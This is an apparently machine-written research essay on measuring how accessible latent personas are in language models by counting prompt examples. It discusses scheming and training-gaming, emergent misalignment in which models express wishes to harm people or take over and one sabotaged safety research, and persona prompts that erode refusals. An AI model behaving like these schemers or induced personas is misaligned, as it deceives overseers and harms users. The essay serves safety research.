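# Prompt length as a measure of how accessible a latent persona is in a language model

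## Personas in language models and the idea of measuring their distance by prompting

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network on a very large collection of documents, adjusting it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. To generate text with a base model, a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

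A prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies at the start. It can contain an instruction, a description of a character, or a series of examples (also called shots) that each demonstrate the wanted behaviour, usually as a question with its answer. A prompt changes the text from which the prediction starts but leaves the network itself unchanged. The context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the network can process at once, limits the prompt's length. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) extended the window of their small research models from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens during training, and large commercial models have much longer windows.

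Predicting text well requires some understanding of who is producing it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model must track what each character knows and wants, and what kind of story the implied author is telling. Similarly, the next line of a forum thread depends on whether the poster is an expert or a crank. A persona is a character of this kind that the model can speak as, with consistent traits, values and habits.

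An AI assistant can be one of these characters. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues got a base model to behave as an assistant by prompting it with fourteen conversations in which the assistant was helpful and letting it continue with a fifteenth. Developers now train the base model to play the assistant, and the result is called a post-trained model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the default character of such a model as a helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant".

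### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, propose the persona selection model to explain how post-training affects the other characters a model can play. In their account, pretraining leaves the model with a probability distribution over personas, including different versions of the Assistant, some helpful and others rude or manipulative. Post-training then updates this distribution roughly as evidence updates beliefs about a set of hypotheses. Each training episode pairs an input with a response. Versions of the Assistant that would have given that response become more probable, and the others become less probable. Post-training leaves a narrower distribution, which the text of a conversation narrows further. One can then predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant character would do.

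Marks and colleagues do not claim that the core of this idea is original. Writers on AI had been describing the language model as a simulator of characters since at least 2022.

The theory's best-known support is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and the model began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, reports a similar result in a Claude model that learned to cheat at coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research. This makes sense if training examples are evidence about a character. A malicious person is more likely than a conscientious one to slip a vulnerability into someone's program, so the examples raise the probability of malicious characters, along with their other traits.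 OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the model, learned from descriptions of bad behaviour, that grew stronger as the misalignment appeared. Turning the pattern up made the model less aligned, and turning it down made the model more aligned.

The theory may explain this too easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than villains, so the theory might also have fit a model that stayed benign. A control experiment removes much of this worry. Researchers kept the insecure code but rewrote the user's requests to ask for it, so that only the code's implications about the person writing it changed. The broad misalignment did not appear.

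Marks and colleagues leave open whether a post-trained model has agency outside any persona, and they think it too strong to say that training merely conditions a text predictor on new evidence. One reason is an experiment in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message where a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability exercise and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. They had the model continue the message from the point where the coin lands. It produced the side that led to the exercise 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, the base model typically gave each side a probability near 50%. Post-training had changed how the model continues the user's text as well as how it writes the Assistant's, which is a reason to be cautious about using a post-trained model's behaviour to infer what its base model was like.

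### The proposal

If the theory is roughly right, each persona has some probability before the model reads any prompt, called its prior mass, π. Researchers cannot read π directly because the network outputs probabilities for tokens, not personas. They can, however, give the model examples of a persona's behaviour, one after another, and watch for the point at which the model keeps up the persona on its own. The probability the model gives the persona after reading the prompt is the posterior. The takeover point, N*, is the number of examples at which the persona becomes as probable as all its alternatives combined.

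The proposal is to measure N* for several personas in the same model, rank them from fewest examples to most, and treat this as a ranking of prior mass, with the largest π first. On this reading, a persona that takes over after 5 examples had a larger prior mass than one that takes over after 80, because an improbable hypothesis needs more evidence than a probable one to reach even odds. This method is meant to give only a ranking. Calculating π from N* would also require the evidence rate, κ, which is the average amount by which one example favours the persona over its alternatives, since on a Bayesian account N* is the persona's initial deficit in log-odds divided by κ.

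### Why a ranking would be worth having

Developers want to know which characters a base model tends to adopt because those tendencies can survive later training. Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data about AI. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models questions that offered an aligned and a misaligned action. When prompted to answer as an AI assistant, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions with no matching synthetic documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were still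 34% and 9%.

A base model's leanings matter, but the same experiment shows that post-training can change how models rank, which makes it harder to predict a finished model's behaviour from its base. Another model was trained on extra documents about AIs behaving badly, and its base version was the worst of the set, at 51%. After post-training, it chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

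The alignment prior described by Tice and colleagues also differs from π. It is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviour once the model is acting as a given persona, whereas π is the probability of the persona itself. Prompting an existing model takes far less compute than studying either quantity through pretraining, since each of their pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

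The literature on scheming gives another reason to measure the distance between personas. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "training-gaming" to describe what a model does when it understands how its developers are training it and therefore aims for high reward. A schemer games training to gain power later. Such a model could look very much like an aligned one in every test, so it is important to know which of the two training is more likely to produce.

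Carlsmith examines the "nearest max-reward goal" argument that training would produce a schemer. According to this argument, by the time a model understands its own situation, its goals will probably not be ones whose pursuit earns the most reward available, but it will already know everything it needs to game its training. The easiest change that raises reward to the maximum is then to give the model a goal that makes gaming worthwhile. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps towards higher reward, would therefore turn the model into a schemer.

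Most of the dispute is about the word "easiest". The large number of goals that would work supports the argument. Almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal gives a model reason to seek power, so one of them is probably close to wherever the model starts. Carlsmith compares this to a house with ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese simply because there are more of them. The comparison is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in one distant neighbourhood. Carlsmith concedes that schemer-like goals may be clustered in this way, because a model that cares only about its current task would need a longer time horizon to have any of them.

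Another reply is that gradient descent changes a model in small steps, and a model halfway to being a schemer may earn no extra reward for that partial change. Earlier training will also have left the model's goals close to what the reward measures. A model that collects round gold things instead of gold coins needs only a small correction, perhaps smaller than the change needed to give it long-term ambitions. And if the model's motives are a mix of habits centred on the task at hand, redirecting all of them is more work than editing one well-defined goal. Carlsmith is left with "some substantive additional worry about schemers" but does not consider the argument decisive.

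One could prompt a base model towards an aligned character and towards a training-gaming one, and compare how much text each needs before it takes over. This measures how much text it takes to shift a model whose parameters stay fixed. Nearness in Carlsmith's sense is instead how much gradient descent it takes to reach each character from a model that is already partly trained and aware of its situation. Using prompt length to estimate this nearness requires assuming that training more easily reaches characters with high prior probability. The persona selection model gives that assumption some support, since it describes training as reweighting the same distribution over characters, but does not guarantee it.

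A smaller difficulty is that prior probabilities add up over a group of characters. A hundred training-gaming characters with a probability of one in ten thousand each are together as likely as a single aligned character with a probability of one in a hundred. A prompt whose examples fit only one of the hundred would make the whole group look far more remote than it is.

### What the proposal takes for granted

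Inferring that a persona has a high prior probability because a few examples elicit it requires three assumptions: the persona has a definite prior probability, the examples act as evidence for it, and each example provides about as much evidence for one persona as for another.

A persona can have a definite prior mass only if the boundary between it and other personas is definite. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, observe that nobody has defined the term precisely and that researchers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". This matters because probabilities sum to one only over hypotheses that exclude each other, and a character can be both a pirate and a liar.

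Experiments by Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that personas are stable enough to measure. They prompted the open model OLMo-3-7B to express a trait such as malice and then to suppress it. The difference between the model's average internal activations in the two cases is called a persona vector, and adding it back while the model writes (activation steering) strengthens the trait. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors could still steer the finished, post-trained model. A persona vector can push the model towards a trait, but it does not measure how often the model would express that trait without steering. The researchers also recorded how reliably each version of the model expressed a trait when prompted to, and this did not appear to track the strength of steering. Ease of prompting and strength of internal representation may well be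 separate quantities.

The premise that examples act as evidence has some direct support. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) took text that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had written in the voice of various characters, returned the model to its default role, and measured the text's surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives a text). Surprisal began well above the baseline and fell as the text went on, which G. interprets as the model gradually updating away from the Assistant. A Bayesian reader would behave this way, but so might a system that picked up the passage's vocabulary and continued in the same style without representing who was speaking. G. presents the Bayesian reading as a plausible hypothesis based on correlations, and has not identified the circuits that would establish it.

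The premise of comparable rates looks the weakest of the three, because a sentence of pirate talk is much stronger evidence of who is speaking than a sentence from a librarian. G. had the model summarise news articles as each of 22 characters, and compared how probable each summary was under its own character and under the Assistant. The difference was large for a dragon or a pirate, and close to zero for a librarian or a professor. When G. asked the model, in its default role, whether it had written the summaries itself, the average probability of a yes was 0.89 for the librarian's and 0.05 for the pirate's.

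Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a librarian has a prior mass of one in a thousand and each example of its text contributes 0.1 nats (the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms), while a pirate has a prior mass of one in a million and each example contributes 2 nats. The librarian needs about 69 examples to reach even odds and the pirate about 7, so the proposal would rank the pirate first although its prior mass is a thousand times smaller. G. also found that characters whose internal activations lay farthest from the Assistant's tended to produce text that gave the most evidence (a correlation of 0.73), so the error may be systematic, with more outlandish characters taking fewer examples to identify. A training-gaming character that imitates a good assistant would, like the librarian, give little evidence per example, and might need a very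 long prompt even if its prior mass were large.

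## What counts as prompt length, and what counts as eliciting a persona

The takeover point measures prompt length in examples. A researcher could instead count tokens, search for the shortest prompt of any kind that brings out the persona, or measure how long a description the model needs. These measures can rank the same personas differently. "Bringing out a persona" is also ambiguous, because a model can give its name as Voldemort and still refuse a harmful request as an ordinary assistant would.

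### Four measures of length

Examples are convenient to count because each one adds, on average, κ nats of evidence for the persona, but they vary in length. Suppose a lecturer persona takes over after 5 examples of 200 tokens each, and a sailor persona after 20 examples of 20 tokens each. The lecturer needs fewer examples but more tokens (1,000 against 400), so which persona counts as more accessible depends on the unit. Token counts also apply to prompts without examples, but they are not obviously a better measure of evidence, since a long answer can be mostly filler. Surprisal is probably a better unit than either.

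*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) adapts a formal definition of the shortest prompt that works from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with an input signal. For a given passage of text and maximum length k, an output is reachable if some prompt of at most k tokens, placed before the passage, makes the model produce that output when it always picks its most probable token. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of passages and outputs if at most a fraction ε of the outputs are unreachable.

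Bhargava and colleagues searched automatically for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen token, using three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. Prompts of 10 tokens or fewer made a model produce the token that actually came next in a Wikipedia passage at least 97% of the time. Some of the tokens to which a model had assigned the lowest probability became the most likely after a prompt of at most four tokens.

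If four tokens can turn the least likely output into the most likely one, the length of the shortest prompt tells us little about an output's prior probability. This result concerns single tokens and may not fully apply to personas, because keeping up a character over many answers is harder. But the search could use any string of tokens, including strings no person would write, and there is no particular reason to think such a string works by giving evidence about who is speaking. A search also gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt, because it may have missed a shorter one.

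How much description a persona needs depends on how much the training data already contains about the character. Batman's name can be enough, because fan fiction and commentary already cover his habits and manner of speech. A character from an unpublished story needs more. Given 300 words about a half-French woman from such a story, a model may bring up wine and cheese for no reason, because a description that short supports little more than a stereotype. With the whole story in the prompt, the model can answer as she would in situations far from the plot.

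Most real people are in the same position as the invented woman. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* that relying on demographic facts alone limited how well models simulate people. To build richer personas, they had 124 people in the United States complete a two-hour protocol with 141 items.

Experiments that hide a character's name suggest that it adds little once a full profile is in the prompt, apparently because the name mostly supplies information that a profile also gives. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the name with a placeholder and had a scoring model rate how well the answers fitted the character, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's average fell from 2.884 to 2.792, and Llama-3.1-405B's did not fall. However, they left in the names of other characters,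 and a model told that its friends are Ron and Hermione can probably infer that it is playing Harry Potter. Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR*, withheld both names and book titles while models chose a character's next action from four options. Restoring them raised every model's accuracy, which Gao and colleagues attribute to prior knowledge of familiar characters, but the models they had trained for the task gained less than two percentage points.

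Description length therefore seems to measure how much the model has learned about a character rather than the character's prior mass. A model can have learned a great deal about Voldemort and almost never write as him unless asked, but description length would still rank him among the most accessible personas.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried both descriptions and examples on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their personas were ten historical figures, such as Darwin and Thucydides, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) described the character, the model identified as that character in 100% of its answers. When the prompt instead contained 32 biographical questions and answers that never stated who the person was, the average fell to 50.4%.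 The more famous characters reached 80–100%, while more obscure ones stayed at 0%. The examples therefore spread the fifteen personas across almost the whole scale, although all of them tied when described.

Even the ranking by examples is partly a ranking by fame, because a fact about someone's birthplace favours that person only if the model knows where they were born. For an obscure figure, κ could be even lower than for the librarian.

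### Copying answers, claiming an identity and adopting values

Suppose a prompt contains thirty answers in a persona's voice and the model writes a thirty-first. The model may only be copying the demonstrated answers, or their format and tone, on questions much like those in the prompt. It may also claim the persona's identity, giving the persona's name and birthplace when asked. Or it may adopt the persona's values, so that its answers change on questions unrelated to the examples.

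Copying from the prompt cannot easily explain a change in answers to unrelated questions. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music, in question-and-answer form. They then asked ten test questions 20 times each, with each question in a separate conversation. Five asked for details such as the speaker's name and year of birth. The other five covered unrelated subjects, such as what the speaker would do as ruler of the world, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment.

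The model identified as Hitler half the time after about 6 facts and almost always by 15. Its alignment score also fell, though it is less clear how far. The post's summary gives a drop from about 92 to about 53, while its results section gives 20–30% at 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell from about 91 to about 74. Models that adopt the identity at similar rates can still differ widely in alignment. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, identified as Hitler around 90% of the time, but its alignment fell only to 70–80%.

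The effect has a counterpart in fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* uses the term "weird generalization" for when a model learns a behaviour from very narrow data and extends it far beyond that data. For instance, fine-tuning on archaic bird names can make a model answer like someone living in the 1800s. But the persona stayed essentially the same when the same bird names were put in the prompt, or when sets of German cities and Israeli dishes were, even with 90 examples.

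Berczi and colleagues think that examples work only if they point to a coherent character who is well represented in the pretraining data. Alternatively, 90 examples may have been too few, because a bird's name is weak evidence about the century the speaker lives in.

A persona's takeover point also depends on the model. GPT-4.1 was harder to push into the Hitler persona than Llama was. But after a single example, GPT-4.1 responded as the murderous Terminator of the 1984 film about 44% of the time, while Llama did so only about 30% of the time after 32 examples.

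A reader tried to reproduce the Hitler result by putting the questions and answers in one message. Llama responded that somebody seemed to be piecing together a profile, then discussed the person in the third person. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that persona induction by examples is "largely role-play". On this account, the model infers from the examples that the user wants a character, then works out which one. N* would then partly measure how much text it takes to get the model to role-play at all.

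To look for a deeper change inside the model, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to tell true statements from false ones. They applied it to false claims that each historical figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an aether. Descriptions and examples changed what the model asserted, but the probe still did not class these claims as true. Even after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, the model maintained such a claim only 14.2% of the time when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that the probe may track plausibility rather than belief, but the fact that the model usually abandoned the claims when challenged also suggests that it did not believe them.

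Studies using personality questionnaires have found a similar gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a statistical model could reliably detect a persona prompt from a language model's self-reported traits, but mostly not from its behaviour on tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) likewise found that personas changed models' self-reports without a matching change in behaviour. A researcher who tested for takeover by asking the model who it is would therefore often conclude too early that the persona had taken over.

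### Measuring identity and values separately

Personascope is the most direct attempt to keep the two apart. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built this test suite as a follow-up to their work on Hitler facts. It runs 30 test items on each combination of model, persona and method of inducing the persona. GPT-4.1 classifies each response using a written rubric, and an item's score is the share of responses in the target category.

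The items feed two scores that run from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth (PAD) covers identity. It combines how often the model identifies as the persona, how rarely it calls itself an AI, whether it denies playing a part, whether it holds on to the identity when asked to step out of character, and how it describes its relationship to the default assistant. Value drift (VD) combines six measures:

- how far the rate of refusing harmful requests drops
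- how willingly the model engages with those requests in character
- how much its refusals wear away over a nine-turn conversation
- misalignment on two separate sets of open questions, which count as two measures
- whether it makes up in-character excuses for knowledge the persona could not have, such as modern programming

The suite records some other items, including personality inventories, without counting them towards either score.

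VD measures little besides drift towards harm. Marie Curie, the benign control, scores near zero however deeply the model adopts her persona. A low VD can therefore mean either that the model did not adopt the persona's values or that those values were already close to the assistant's.

Berczi and colleagues tested the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Curie on GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5. They induced the personas in four ways: biographical examples in the prompt, a system prompt, plain fine-tuning, and gated fine-tuning, which ties the persona to a tag in the prompt. They also tried a tagged version of the biographical examples. They fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, and only for Voldemort and Stalin.

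| Method | Identity (PAD) | Value drift (VD) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Gated fine-tuning, with the tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt, name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt, two sentences | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The model introduced itself as Voldemort when given 32 examples, after either kind of fine-tuning, and when given a two-sentence description. But the description moved its values about seven times as far as the 32 examples did. If we compared the prompts by length alone, Voldemort would look far more accessible with the description than with the examples.

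This comparison mixes two different things, because an instruction tells a post-trained model what to do, and post-training has taught it to comply. The name-only prompt shows how much the instruction matters. The name produced most of the identity score but less than a third of the drift, and the rest came with an explicit request to answer in character. The examples were also biographical, and examples of Voldemort's moral choices might well have moved the model's values further.

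The ranking of the other methods also varies. Sturgeon and colleagues had a judge rate how well Llama stayed in character when answering open-ended questions about its outlook. Fine-tuning scored 86.8 out of 100, a system prompt 59.0, and 32 examples 30.4. On GPT-4.1, however, the system prompt beat fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues' fine-tuned models also had the persona's system prompt during the test, which probably explains some of the difference. Examples had the weakest effect on values in both studies, although gated fine-tuning tied with them on GPT-4.1.

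Examples left Claude Haiku 4.5 near its baseline, and a system prompt raised its PAD to only 0.35, against 0.96 for Llama. Claude rarely refused the identity questions and mostly kept answering as the assistant, so refusals do not explain these results. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is the likely cause. If they are right, a very large N* for Voldemort in Claude would measure that training and would be weak evidence of how probable Voldemort was in the base model.

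No combination tested had low PAD and high VD. This might mean that a model adopts a persona's values only after adopting its identity. However, every method tested supplied an identity to adopt. The insecure-code experiments produced hostile models from training data that named no character, so the absence of this combination may reflect the choice of methods. The opposite combination, high PAD and low VD, was common. For example, Spiral, a persona associated with OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached a PAD of 0.81 after a short seed prompt, but the model still refused all 40 harmful requests.

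These scores rest on small samples. Most combinations had 8 samples per item, and the main Voldemort comparison had 32. The confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between judges, training runs or phrasings. Re-scoring the main Voldemort comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 made little difference. No PAD score changed by more than 0.01, and the largest change in VD was from 0.64 to 0.58. Rewording the system prompt also made little difference, as long as the new wording kept the request to stay in character.

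The wording of the test questions mattered much more. When Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones, the rate at which Voldemort made in-character excuses fell from 0.94 to 0.55, and the score on another item fell from 0.80 to zero. Whether a persona appears to have taken over can therefore depend on how the questions are phrased.

### A working definition

N* is best defined as the smallest number of examples at which the model is as likely as not to behave as the persona on held-out questions, with the prompt format fixed. Held-out questions are ones whose answers do not appear in the examples. This definition counts examples because their number has the clearest role in the Bayesian account. It uses behaviour on unrelated questions because a model is least likely to produce that behaviour just by copying the examples or giving the persona's name.

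Let p(N) be the probability that an answer fits the persona, averaged over the held-out questions and over many random selections of N examples. N* is then the smallest N for which

log [ p(N) / (1 − p(N)) ] ≥ 0,

which is the point where p(N) reaches one half. Averaging over selections matters because one unusually revealing set of examples could make a persona look close.

Even odds in behaviour match even odds in the posterior only if the questions separate the persona well from its alternatives. Suppose that the persona gives a recognisable answer with probability a, the alternatives give the same answer with probability b, and the posterior is q. Then

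p = qa + (1 − q)b,

and a posterior of one half gives p = (a + b)/2. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.02, the persona has drawn level when only 31% of the answers look like its own. If one waited for 50%, N* would come out too large. One should choose questions for which a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, or estimate both and move the threshold.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for using a fixed format in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*. They changed one attribute of a described person at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much the log-odds of the model's answer changed. They then estimated how training had strengthened or weakened each effect, and tested whether estimates from one prompt predicted answers under another. When the wording changed, fresh estimates did better than rescaled old ones in all six pairs of base and trained models.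 When only the examples in the prompt changed, the old estimates remained useful in four of the six pairs. This suggests that the examples can vary between trials while the text around them stays the same.

The model also has to stay fixed. Sturgeon and colleagues and Berczi and colleagues all used post-trained models. Estimating how accessible a persona is after pretraining alone would require measuring N* in the base model, where a system prompt has no special authority and examples are the more natural form of evidence.

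Some personas will not reach even odds before the researcher runs out of examples or the context window fills up. For the persona behind the archaic bird names, the experiment on Llama shows only that N* is greater than 90. Personas like this belong together at the end of a ranking, in no particular order.

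## In-context learning as inference about who is speaking

The working definition counts examples because each one should shift the model's probabilities in a regular way, an effect generally called in-context learning. According to the best-known theory of this effect, the examples serve as evidence about where the text comes from. Ranking personas by N*, as proposed, works only if something like this theory is true.

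### Predicting text from an unknown source

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) assumes that every training document has a hidden property, called its concept, that stays the same throughout. A Wikipedia biography, for example, usually gives a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. A model predicts such a document better if it can infer the concept early, and the same ability lets it learn from a prompt. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then stops after Marie Curie's name, GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

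A model that had learned the training distribution perfectly would average the predictions of all concepts, weighting each by its posterior:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over concepts. After one or two examples, many concepts still have some weight. With more examples, the weight moves to the concept that fits best, and the model's predictions become nearly those of that concept alone. Xie and colleagues had tasks in mind, but the writer of a document also usually stays the same throughout, so a persona can take the place of a concept in this formula.

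Prompts complicate the theory because they are unlike ordinary documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to the name of somebody else. Each join between two examples is therefore improbable, and it may be more probable under a wrong concept than under the right one. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top prediction still becomes the best available one as the number of examples grows, if the evidence inside each example outweighs the possible error at the join. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet because they add evidence without adding joins.

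GINC is an artificial dataset made to test the theory with known concepts. It is generated from a mixture of five hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. Each state combines an entity, comparable to Einstein, with a property, comparable to nationality. The entity tends to persist while the property changes, and a concept is the set of probabilities for moving from one property to another. The 1,000 training documents total about 10 million tokens. Each document follows one of five equally likely concepts.

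Xie and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design, on these documents. The transformers had 4, 12 or 16 layers. They then gave the networks prompts with up to 64 examples from one concept, each 3 to 10 tokens long, and had them predict the last token of a new example. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 of the longest examples, the 4-layer transformer was right 60% of the time, the 16-layer transformer 85%, and the LSTM 96%.

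The LSTM used examples better even though its loss on held-out text was 1.35, slightly worse than the largest transformer's 1.33. Evidently, two models can predict documents about equally well and still differ in how well they use examples, which is another reason to compare values of N* only within one model.

In-context learning disappeared when transformers were trained on a single concept or on random transitions instead of a mixture of concepts. It also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from training. The Bayesian account predicts this last failure, because a concept with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. But the five training concepts in GINC had equal priors, so these experiments could not show whether a rarer concept needs more examples.

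### From prior mass to the takeover point

The theory predicts that it does, and by how much. Take a persona with prior mass π, so that all its alternatives together have 1 − π, and a prompt with examples e₁ to e_N. Bayes' rule gives the posterior of the persona and of the alternatives. Dividing one by the other removes the term they share and leaves the posterior odds:

posterior odds = [π / (1 − π)] × [p(e₁, …, e_N | persona) / p(e₁, …, e_N | alternatives)].

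The probability of a series of examples is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms therefore turns the second factor into a sum with one term per example:

posterior log-odds = log [π / (1 − π)] + Σ log [p(eᵢ | persona, earlier examples) / p(eᵢ | alternatives, earlier examples)].

Each term in the sum is the evidence from one example, in nats, and κ is the average term. After N examples, the log-odds are then log [π / (1 − π)] + κN. The takeover point is where this reaches zero:

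N* = log [(1 − π) / π] / κ ≈ log(1/π) / κ,

with the approximation holding when π is small.

If each example is three times as likely under the persona as under the alternatives, it adds κ = log 3, or about 1.10 nats, of evidence for the persona. A persona with a prior of 1 in 1,000 starts with a deficit of 6.9 nats. Dividing by 1.10 gives 6.3, so the persona becomes more probable than the alternatives at the seventh example. With a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, the deficit is 13.8 nats and this happens at the thirteenth example, so a persona that is a thousand times rarer needs only six more examples. If each example is only 1.2 times as likely under the persona, κ falls to 0.18 nats and even the 1-in-1,000 persona needs 38 examples.

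The formula conditions on earlier examples, so a repeated example adds little evidence about who is speaking. Any speaker is likely to repeat text that has already appeared in the prompt. Xie and colleagues got results consistent with this when they had GPT-3 predict the last word of short passages. It scored 69.8% with five examples, 69.6% when the prompt repeated the same five, and 71.4% with ten different ones. The gaps are small, but they suggest that N* should count distinct examples.

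As the prompt grows, alternatives that fit it badly also drop out, leaving the close competitors. In a hypothetical case, a persona has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and each example favours it by a factor of 3 over almost every alternative. One similar character, with a prior of 1 in 100, fits nearly as well, so each example favours the persona over it by a factor of only 1.2. The persona then needs 13 examples to become more likely than not, instead of the 7 it would need without that competitor. Similarly, a sailor persona may need many examples because they suit a pirate almost equally well, even if a few would rule out the Assistant.

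### The cost of prompting and the cost of sampling

A more direct way to measure π would be to have a base model write many texts without a prompt and count how often the persona appears. It takes 1/π texts on average to see the persona once, whereas the number of examples needed in a prompt to elicit it grows only with log(1/π).

| Prior mass | Unprompted texts, on average | Examples, if each is 3 times likelier | Examples, if each is 1.2 times likelier |
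|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 38 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13 | 76 |

Prompting takes little work even for rare personas because each example multiplies the odds of the persona, tripling them at a ratio of 3. The researcher still has to try each prompt length on many questions and many selections of examples, so the total work is greater than the table shows, but it does not grow a thousandfold when the persona becomes a thousand times rarer.

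Prompt length gives a less precise estimate of π than sampling does. If every example triples the odds, an error of one example in N* changes the estimate of π by a factor of 3. Errors in κ have a larger effect. For the 1-in-1,000,000 persona, overestimating κ by 10% makes π look about four times smaller than it is. Sampling needs no estimate of κ, and if a persona appears 100 times in a sample, its frequency gives π to within about 10%. Counting would therefore be a useful check on a ranking by prompt length for personas common enough to sample.

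### Evidence that looks like nonsense

*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) gives a reason not to judge κ by how characteristic the examples seem when we read them. Radmard prompted two open models to play either an aligned character or one that gives dangerous advice in a single area, such as medicine or finance. After the model answered some safety questions in character, Radmard asked it grammatical but meaningless yes-or-no questions, about things like whistling teaspoons, and recorded the probability of each answer.

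Radmard then picked the yes-or-no questions whose answers best separated the two characters. A fresh conversation contained only these questions, each with the answer more typical of one character. To measure the effect, Radmard compared the probabilities the model gave to prewritten aligned and misaligned answers, and subtracted the effect of the same questions with random answers. In most cases, the model shifted towards the character whose typical answers were in the conversation. In Mistral Small 24B, the shift extended to safety areas other than the one in which the character had given bad advice.

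When Radmard removed the instruction to play a character but left the dangerous advice in the first conversation, Mistral's answers to the nonsense questions had the opposite effect later. Radmard suggests that the unexplained advice may have put the model into a defensive persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, only answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every area. Choosing the most revealing questions also amplified the effect. The forum LessWrong rejected Radmard's post under its quality rules for writing about AI. The experiment makes it plausible that such evidence exists, but not that it is common in ordinary prompts.

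If it exists, a researcher has to obtain κ from the model's probabilities. G. made this kind of measurement by comparing how probable a summary was under its own character and under the Assistant.

### The dispute over whether models update this way

The derivation describes an ideal predictor, and a real network may only resemble one. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a property that a Bayesian learner must have whenever the order of the data carries no information. For example, a model might read the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and give the next patient a 60% chance of recovery. If it then invents results for 25 more patients and forecasts again, the new forecast may be higher or lower in any one run. If the model is Bayesian, the new forecasts must still average 60% over many runs, because it has learned nothing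 new. Statisticians call a series of forecasts with this property a martingale.

Falck and colleagues gave models simulated coin flips, numbers from a bell curve, and short texts about patients who did or did not have a symptom and a disease. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several OpenAI models, and compared the data each model generated with data from a Bayesian reference. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became more frequent when they generated 100. Every model tested on the bell curve numbers except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the medical texts. In another test, uncertainty about the coin shrank more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than it would in a Bayesian learner. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

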